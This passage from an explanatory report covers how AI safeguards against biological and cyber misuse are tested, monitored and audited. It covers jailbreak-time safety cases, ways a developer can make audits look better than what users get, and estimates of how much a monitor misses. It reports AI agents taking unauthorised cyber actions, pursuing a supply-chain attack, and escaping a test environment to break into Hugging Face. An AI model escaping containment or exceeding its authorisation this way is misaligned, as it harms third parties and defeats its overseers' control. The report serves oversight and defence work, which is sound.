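3. Gather evidence from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of it or check what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong at launch.
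5. Decide whether the evidence and the retesting plan together meet the requirements. The Institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise the reasoning, and in publishing it with sensitive parts removed.

A developer's written requirements are the most useful aid for telling permitted answers from failures. If the developer writes down in advance what the safeguards must prevent, an evaluator can check an answer against those requirements. Writing them in advance also makes it harder to choose a convenient definition of failure after seeing the results.

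The procedure doesn't set a pass mark. The developer writes the requirements and judges whether the evidence meets them, so one company could accept safeguards that an expert breaks in an hour while another requires them to hold for a week. To choose between these standards, a developer needs a way to estimate risk from how long the safeguards hold against an expert.

### From testing effort to expected harm

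Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to make this conversion. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose model could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm, and several of the writers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It aims to prove that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The argument has five main premises:

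- The model can add serious risk in only one way, by helping novices along one known path to harm.
- Tests show the least time that a novice would need to get around the safeguards.
- Given that time, the added risk is below the limit, and would stay below it for at least a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.
- The developer will notice rising risk and correct it within a month, if necessary by restricting access.
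- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

If all five hold, the risk stays below the limit.

The evidence for the second premise comes from a red team. Each member tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many requests the member has fulfilled against the hours spent. A score from 0 to 1 compares each answer with what the unguarded model would have given. When the developer would have banned a member's account, it tells the member and adds time to their total instead, because a ban would interrupt the work. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

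The developer then estimates the yearly risk from

risk = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage done by a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. The added risk, or uplift, is the result with the guarded assistant minus the result with no assistant.

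Safeguards enter the formula as lost time. If getting around them takes time *E*, progress that would have taken *t* with the unguarded model takes *t* + *E*:

*p*(guarded, *t* + *E*) = *p*(unguarded, *t*)

Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and half give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. Each week of work raises the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points without an assistant and by 0.2 points with an unguarded one. The average chance of success is then 1% without the assistant and 4% with it, so the unguarded assistant adds 0.3 successful attempts a year. If novices have to spend half their time getting around the safeguards, their average chance falls to 2%, and the assistant adds 0.1 successful attempts a year. In this invented example, the safeguards remove two-thirds of the added risk.

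A universal jailbreak changes the result because the attacker has to find it only once. If a novice working 40 hours a week can find one in seven hours and then reuse it, they lose only seven hours out of 400 or 1,200, and the safeguards remove only about 1% of the added risk. Safeguards that experts can break in seven hours are therefore useful mainly if novices would take much longer, or if they have to keep finding new jailbreaks. The imaginary developer tries to make them do so by banning accounts and by retraining its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

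Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when someone finds a universal jailbreak after launch. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responds within one month would act in time. This works only if an attempt to cause harm takes months. They concede that their approach is hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause harm within days.

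### The weakest step

The argument is weakest where it converts the time a red team took to get around the safeguards into an absolute amount of harm. That step depends on how many people will attempt a rare catastrophe and how much damage a success would do. Nobody can measure either number, and Clymer and colleagues take both from expert judgement. If 100 novices a year made an attempt instead of ten, the added risk in the example would be ten times higher, and no test of the safeguards would reveal this.

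The comparison between guarded and unguarded models is more reliable. In the example, the safeguards remove two-thirds of the added risk whether ten people try or 100, because the number of attempts and the damage cancel out. The method is therefore better for choosing between two sets of safeguards than for proving that either is good enough.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model and acknowledge that it relies on assumptions "some of which are false". They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The calculation assumes, for example, that attempts are independent, although a jailbreak posted online would help every attacker at once. Too much caution is also a problem, because a calculation that always predicts danger would burden companies needlessly.

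Two other premises are questionable. The case covers novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't address Jens Kuhn's worry that chatbots could help skilled biologists. The evidence that the developer will act within a month is the developer's own policy, which it might be slow to follow if that meant withdrawing a profitable product.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the case as one of several options. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that society has become better at withstanding misuse.

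### What the joint tests found

AISI has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI's for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their classifiers, along with details of the safeguards' design, known weaknesses, classifier scores and information about content policy. This access comes closer than any purely outside test to giving evaluators what they need to distinguish an answer the developer permits from a failure of the safeguards.

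The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the time rose from 10 minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one, which the report gives as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. It also reports weaknesses in every system tested.

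The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the figure as the time AISI took to find a universal jailbreak. But Davies, who presented the result, called time a rough measure and said that his team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The ten minutes was therefore the time needed to apply a known method, while the seven hours presumably included the search for a new one. Resisting known attacks is a real improvement, but the ratio probably overstates how much harder it became to discover an attack.

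The result also covers only a narrow set of requests, since testers can break the same model's safeguards much faster on topics other than biological misuse. Breaking the safeguards of the newest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company.

Davies argues that these gains came from investment in classifiers and training, not from models becoming more intelligent. FAR.AI's summary of Davies' talk reports an *R*² of 0.097 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which means that a straight-line relation with capability accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The data come from a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, not from the joint tests, and capability was measured with a set of science questions that Davies called flawed. Still, the result gives users little reason to assume that a more capable model has stronger safeguards.

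AISI's successful attacks on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 replace the 2025 figures as the latest evidence that the strongest safeguards still fail against experts with inside access. These attacks don't show whether the seven-hour figure has since risen or fallen, because cyber safeguards and biology safeguards may take quite different amounts of time to break.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert work become a poorer measure of how difficult an attack is, and the number of queries and the price of computing matter more. The Institute's September 2026 study of GPT-6 Astra doesn't update the jailbreak times, because it measured how often the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

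### How much access an audit needs

Extra access is more useful for some purposes than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit, with a small neural network trained for the task as the auditor. They varied how much access the auditor had to the audited model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large it was. None of the three tasks tested safeguards against misuse.

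In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data. Making many queries instead of few reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was fairly large, and using a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

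Another task was to detect when the imaginary developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible, as it sometimes did. When the auditor saw only the final prediction, it did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries it made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, seeing the last hidden layer by 0.06 and seeing the first by 0.05. (Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between input and output.) The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains traces of what the input really was.

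The last task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added almost nothing. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But even with full access and the most data, the auditor did much worse on new kinds of lies, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.99 on the kind it had trained on.

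Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another, for instance by accepting less access in return for more queries. If the same pattern holds for safeguards, an auditor who wants to estimate how often forbidden requests get through should ask for many realistic test requests, and one who doubts that the answers are genuine should ask for access to the model's internals. This is a guess until someone runs the experiment on safeguards. Two of the tasks also used tiny models, and in the lie detection task a detector trained on one kind of deception did badly on others, so detectors trained on past jailbreaks may miss new ones.

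### When auditors see better behaviour than users do

An audit describes what users get only if the company treats the auditor like a user. The company could present a better picture in several ways, each of which requires a different kind of access to detect:

| How an audit can look too good | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model to refuse the known test prompts | New prompts that the developer hasn't seen, or the training data |
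| The auditor's account has stricter safeguards than a customer's | The same requests sent from ordinary accounts, or the deployment settings |
| The company's server returns an answer from another model or to another input | Activations recorded for the same request |
| The company reports only its best test runs | Full internal reports, and lasting access to the same version so that others can repeat the tests |

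Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can use training to change the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor can compare accounts without access to the model's internals. Suppose the auditor sends 100 forbidden requests from the official test account and the same 100 from ordinary accounts that the company can't identify. The official account gets one forbidden answer and the ordinary accounts get ten. If all the accounts had the same safeguards, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about once in 100 comparisons. The auditor would need the company's permission in advance, and should spread the requests over many accounts so that tighter settings for suspicious users don't hide the difference.

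A difference doesn't prove that the company cheated. The auditor may have tested an early version that the company changed before release. Charnock and colleagues note that this can easily happen over a 20-day test. Companies also have good reasons to treat testers differently, for example by not banning their accounts. To tell whether the company meant to deceive, the auditor needs the deployment settings for both accounts and a record of which version was running.

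Access to activations isn't a complete defence, because a determined company could falsify those too. Goyal and colleagues expect faking many layers consistently to be harder than swapping one answer. Their simulated developer returned the real activations for the substituted input and didn't try to disguise them.

### A proposed standard for biological misuse

Even honest tests are hard to compare if every company reports different things. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

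1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard form, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
3. Assess each major deployment separately, because the same model may have different safeguards for different users or on different platforms.
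4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as a model gives more biological uplift, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when it learns something new.
6. Set up trusted access for vetted researchers as models become better at science.
7. Where trusted access loosens the restrictions on a model, add other kinds of oversight to compensate.

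The recommendation on separate deployments would remove a common source of confusion. A single safety figure for the model behind Fable and Mythos, for example, would describe at most one of them. Reporting how well a model performs after a bypass is also useful, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. A bypass that leaves the model fully capable, as AISI's attacks on Sol seemed to do, is more serious.

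The recommendations call for rates and procedures, so they wouldn't settle whether a particular answer was permitted. GovAI also says they aren't a complete plan. Today's tests focus mostly on the model and leave out much of what account checks and later monitoring contribute. GovAI therefore sketches a wider framework that would combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. Combining them requires care, because quick account bans might make up for a weak classifier against a novice who needs months of help, but not against an expert who needs one answer. The report gives its authors' views and hasn't been formally peer reviewed.

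### Objections to sharing access

Much of what GovAI wants reported comes from tests that only the developer can run. Outsiders can't check the results without inside access, which companies have several reasons to refuse.

Commercial secrecy is one objection to giving auditors inside access. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and reply that auditors don't need to take anything away. Auditors could run white-box tests through a programming interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, develop tests on a mock model for the company to run on the real one, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, where secrecy matters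 at least as much.

The reply is persuasive for the most sensitive material, but not complete. Word probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure. Their comparison with employees is still a good one, because companies trust their own staff with the weights even though they regularly hire researchers from competitors, who bring their knowledge with them.

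Security is a harder problem because an evaluator may hold a version of the model that refuses nothing, along with notes on how to get past the classifiers, and a thief could use both. Charnock and colleagues recommend making accounts temporary, recording every action and giving each evaluator only what the work requires. They think measures like these, which other industries already use, can probably control the risk.

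Events in 2026 suggest that this was somewhat optimistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. In October, it described how it had tightened the security of its tests and what work remained. Evaluators have to prove that they can contain the models they receive. But keeping the tests inside the company doesn't remove the danger, since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that July and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

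Developers also have limited staff to supervise outside tests, especially just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest one contact person at each company and standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate each test from scratch. The staffing objection carries less weight for the largest developers, which can afford to hire a few more people.

The last objection is that inside access can make evaluators less independent. A company that decides who gets in, for how long and what they may publish has power over anyone who wants to return. Goyal and colleagues describe how three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers saw things that no outsider could have seen, but they could address only seven questions agreed with OpenAI in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public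 information from their report.

Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where the law restricts conflicts of interest and regulators enforce the rules. AI companies could also publish the terms of each test, including what the evaluators asked for and didn't get, so readers can judge how much a clean result shows. Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many independent ones with little. A company might offer the independent group extra queries to compensate, which could work for estimating rates. It wouldn't help auditors who suspect the answers themselves are false, because in the simulation no number of queries made up for seeing only the final prediction.

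## The developer's own monitoring records, and audits of them

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, and hundreds of users asked it how to make poisons and biological weapons. Some got detailed instructions. The Wall Street Journal revealed this on 25 July 2026, citing current and former employees of AI companies, among others. Outside testers could not have discovered these exchanges, because the evidence was in OpenAI's own records.

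*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the Journal's article. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons. The company banned the users but didn't notify the authorities.

Antena 3's *WSJ*, a longer summary in Romanian, describes a user who received detailed instructions for making the poison ricin and then talked about killing their parents. OpenAI suspended this account too, again without telling the authorities. The company says it notifies them when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, so it presumably decided that this conversation didn't meet that standard.

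OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or plans that could hurt people, and evaluates every model before release. A spokesperson said its safeguards have become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. OpenAI also said it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The bans support the claim that it can identify such attempts, but they don't show what share it identifies.

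### What the ChatGPT case establishes

The public accounts say most about conversations that OpenAI caught after ChatGPT had answered:

| What happened to the request | What the public accounts establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused or blocked it | OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests | How many it stopped |
| ChatGPT answered, and OpenAI found out later | Some users got detailed answers, and OpenAI banned the accounts | How many got them, how soon OpenAI noticed, and what alerted it |
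| ChatGPT answered, and nobody noticed | Nothing | Whether this happened, and how often |

Pearl notes that the Journal doesn't fully explain how OpenAI detected the queries. A monitor that flags a conversation within an hour is a working safeguard, though a late one, but if an employee came across the same conversation months later, the safeguards had missed it. Employees may have found some of the conversations that way, since The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that they kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk that summer and lowered the rating in the autumn.

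The ban doesn't show that every answer broke OpenAI's rules. A company can ban someone for what they ask, even if the model's reply was harmless. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI may have permitted some of the answers for that reason.

An outsider could have learned very little of this at the time. Each user saw their own answer and later lost their account, but could not have known about the other users. An outside tester who sent the same question would have seen at most one more answer.

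The number is hard to interpret. Hundreds of users are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's traffic, which is about 2.5 billion prompts a day. But the system could have caught nearly everyone it was meant to catch, or only one in fifty, and still produced a count in the hundreds. Pearl places these users in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder counts them from that summer onwards, which could mean a much lower monthly rate.

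Other retellings make the finding sound broader. Herald Business writes that most chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, are similarly vulnerable, while Antena 3 reports only that users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. The AI-written summary in an OECD incident database entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), calls the instructions "detailed and accurate", though the experts had said this of only some of them.

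Nobody has established what most of these users intended. People familiar with the questions put to the other chatbots couldn't tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots' limits. The intentions of ChatGPT's users are also unclear, except perhaps for the one who spoke of killing.

### Why developers are uncertain too

A developer can see the whole conversation, the account's history and every classifier score, and still not know whether the user is an attacker or a scientist. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of possible biological misuse and said it couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It chose to err on the side of caution because missing a real attack could have severe consequences.

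In May 2026, a classifier blocked a user's request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Such work can contribute to vaccines, and the application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked it to a military institute. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform, which passed rejected prompts to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic's records would show a successful block even if another model then wrote the application. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities.

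Another user, a researcher outside the US, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the work continued on weaker ones, which mostly helped with data analysis and study design. Anthropic estimated that this gave only limited uplift. It eventually banned the account, but its safeguards had let the messages through. A reviewer who read any one of them alone might have found nothing objectionable.

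These cases show that "harmful" in a developer's records is a judgement that another reviewer might not share. The developer is also uncertain about the conversations that nobody reviewed.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

Suppose a developer's monitor checks 1,000,000 conversations and flags 200. Reviewers read all 200 and confirm that 180 are harmful. The monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 90%. Precision is easy to measure because reviewers have to read the flagged conversations anyway, but it doesn't show how many harmful conversations the monitor missed.

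To find that out, the developer has to look at conversations that the monitor did not flag. Say reviewers read 5,000 of these, chosen at random, and find one harmful answer. There are 999,800 unflagged conversations in all, so the estimate is

missed ≈ 999,800 × 1 / 5,000 ≈ 200

share caught ≈ 180 / (180 + 200) ≈ 47%

A monitor with 90% precision may thus catch fewer than half of the harmful conversations. But this estimate depends on a single find, and chance could easily have produced none or two. With one find in 5,000, the exact 95% interval for the number of missed conversations is about 5 to 1,100, which corresponds to a monitor that caught between 97% and 14% of the harmful conversations.

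A few other results show how much depends on the size of the check:

| Unflagged conversations read | Harmful ones found | Estimated number missed (95% interval) | Share caught (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 (0 to 740) | 100% (20% to 100%) |
| 5,000 | 1 | 200 (5 to 1,100) | 47% (14% to 97%) |
| 5,000 | 2 | 400 (50 to 1,400) | 31% (11% to 79%) |
| 100,000 | 20 | 200 (120 to 310) | 47% (37% to 60%) |

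Even if a check finds nothing, the monitor may have caught only a fifth of the cases it should have. (The upper limit of 740 missed cases comes from a two-sided interval. The rule of three, which is one-sided, would give 600.) Reading 100,000 conversations would give a much more useful answer, but at two minutes each it would take one person over 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

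Reviewers' mistakes distort this estimate, just as graders' mistakes distort test results. If reviewers wrongly label one in 5,000 harmless conversations as harmful, we would expect one such false finding in the sample even if the monitor had missed nothing. A second expert should therefore read every conversation they label as harmful.

### Other ways to find misses

Reviewers find more missed harmful conversations when they look where misses are likely. Most monitors score each conversation and flag those above a threshold, so conversations just below it are a good place to start. Suppose 10,000 unflagged conversations are close to the threshold. Reviewers read 2,500 of them and find 40 harmful ones, which suggests about 160 in that group. They read another 2,500 from the remaining 989,800 unflagged conversations and find none.

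The developer now has good evidence that the monitor missed well over a hundred conversations, which the single find could not provide. But by the rule of three, the large group could still contain up to about 1,200 more. The monitor would have scored these as harmless, perhaps because nobody had thought of that kind of request when training it. Reading conversations near the threshold helps the developer decide where to set it, but can't rule out a safeguard gap of this sort.

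Developers can also plant conversations they know to be harmful in the traffic and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 82% to 95%. This estimate is far more precise than the one from the random check and takes much less work, but it applies only to conversations like the planted ones. If a monitor catches 90% of the planted conversations and a large random check gives an estimate of 47%, the most likely explanation is that the developer planted the kinds of misuse it already knew about.

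Another method is to run a newer classifier over old conversations. Suppose it finds 200 harmful ones in the same million, and the old monitor had caught 120 of these, or 60%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the old monitor also caught 60% of all the harmful conversations. It caught 180, so the total would be 300. Together they found 260, so both missed about 40. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

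The mistakes probably aren't independent, because one company's classifiers tend to learn from similar examples. A request that gets past one will often get past the other, which would make the true total higher than 300. Re-scanning also works only while the company keeps the conversations, and it kept Fable 5's for 30 days.

Anthropic has searched selected accounts in this way. According to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Because Anthropic chose accounts it already had reason to suspect, the result doesn't show how common such research is among other users.

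User reports are another source, but a weak one for this kind of harm, because someone who wanted dangerous instructions and got them has no reason to report it. Reports are more likely to come from people who found a harmful answer by accident or were testing the system, so they may reveal gaps that the company's own reviewers did not think to look for.

### What companies publish about bans and errors

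Developers publish two kinds of evidence about misuse. System cards mostly give results on prepared tests, such as the percentages of safe answers that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. Threat reports describe real cases that the company found.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which contains the five biology cases, covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel activity it has identified and states that they "aren't typical misuse". They are useful for learning what attackers try, but they can't be used to estimate how often misuse happens or how much of it Anthropic catches.

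Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. It says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may be the reason. But the public could use Fable for only about nine weeks of the period, and the finding doesn't rule out attacks that Anthropic's monitoring missed.

Ban totals have the same limitation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had identified through automated safeguards and its own investigations and banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. If the total doubled the next year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection, stricter rules, or banned users opening new accounts. Readers couldn't tell which without an estimate of how many violating accounts Anthropic missed each year.

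Anthropic's Risk Report lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and threat intelligence among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. To judge how well these work together, a reader would need the results of a random check like the one in the example, including the number of conversations read, the number found harmful and the definition of "harmful". Publishing these results would give an attacker little help, since they don't reveal which conversations got through. Developers may still be reluctant, because an honest estimate could be embarrassingly wide, such as "between 14% and 97%".

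OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that threat actors may use different AI models at various points in their work, so one company's report may also cover only part of what a user did.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Companies could let independent auditors check their records, as they do with their financial accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, and defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information.

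Because some audits justify more confidence than others, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, whose models are at most about a year behind the best.
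- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, which isn't feasible yet either, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

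In the example, an auditor at the lowest level of access might receive the developer's figures (5,000 conversations read, one harmful) and check the arithmetic. With more access, the auditor could draw a new sample and have independent experts read it. The auditor would need the highest level of access to be sure that the company hadn't removed awkward conversations beforehand. Today's audits therefore can't rule out a determined fraud, though they could still expose a monitor that performs worse than the company believes.

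Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A catch rate measured in May would lapse if the developer replaced the classifier in June. They would combine occasional deep audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or incident.

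Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if audits became normal. To address this conflict of interest, the paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

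### The records an auditor would need

Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors should be able to see. An auditor who wants to know how many harmful answers went unnoticed needs a narrower set of records:

| Record | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The detailed content policy, with the dates of changes | Whether the developer permitted an answer when the model gave it |
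| A random sample of unflagged conversations, which the auditor draws | How many harmful answers the monitor missed |
| Classifier scores and thresholds | Whether a miss was a near thing or part of a gap |
| The time of each flag, review and ban | Whether a safeguard acted before the answer, an hour later or after months |
| Reviewers' decisions, including those they reversed | How consistently the company applies the word "harmful" |
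| Records of deleted conversations and closed accounts | Whether the sample left anything out |

With these records, an auditor could usually determine which explanation fits the fourth paragraph on bird flu.

Privacy is the most serious objection to handing over the sample. Nearly all unflagged conversations are innocent, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. An auditor who reads 100,000 of them would intrude on many users to find perhaps twenty harmful answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise it for them. A summary protects users better, but the AI system might miss the same harmful answers as the monitor, and the audit would then fail to count them. It seems better to have people read a smaller sample with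 identifying details removed.

### An investigation on the company's terms

The six-day investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the company's terms can limit even a well-informed outside inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes these terms in unusual detail. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

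OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and asked them to add one of the seven agreed questions. The questions covered what the AI agents had done and why, but not how well the safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI's separate report gives the full account of the events before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see that report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

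They also depended on OpenAI for their data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search. To check the larger set, they took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. An auditor could test a company's monitoring records in the same way, by picking events at random and checking whether the records contain them.

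OpenAI had the right to redact the investigators' report, but the investigators state that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

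OpenAI seems to have cooperated more than it had to, extending a two-day visit to six days and sharing more data when asked. But under the terms, nobody outside the company could determine why its safeguards failed, which is the question that matters most for other users of those safeguards.

### What the law requires

US federal law doesn't require AI companies to report users who ask for help with weapons, or to restrict such questions, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI therefore broke no federal reporting rule when it banned the ChatGPT users without notifying anyone. Antena 3 reports that some states have adopted their own rules, but that concern for privacy and the industry's growth has kept notification mostly voluntary.

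California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the duty to report. A harmful answer that has not yet hurt anyone would usually fall outside the definition, even if the company knew about it.

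The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Act defines these mainly by the harm they caused, such as death, serious damage to someone's health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a dangerous answer that caused no such harm would probably not need to be reported.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would go further. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including those involving biological and chemical threats, to the authorities within seven days. The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Depending on how regulators interpreted "safety incident", the bill might cover conversations like those in the Journal's article once the company had found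 them.

Even under a broad reporting duty, a company can't report a harmful answer that nobody noticed. Such a duty could also discourage companies from looking. In the example, a developer that reads 100,000 unflagged conversations might have twenty incidents to report, while one that reads none has nothing to report and looks safer. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by requiring every developer to read a random sample of a set size and report how many conversations it read and how many were harmful.
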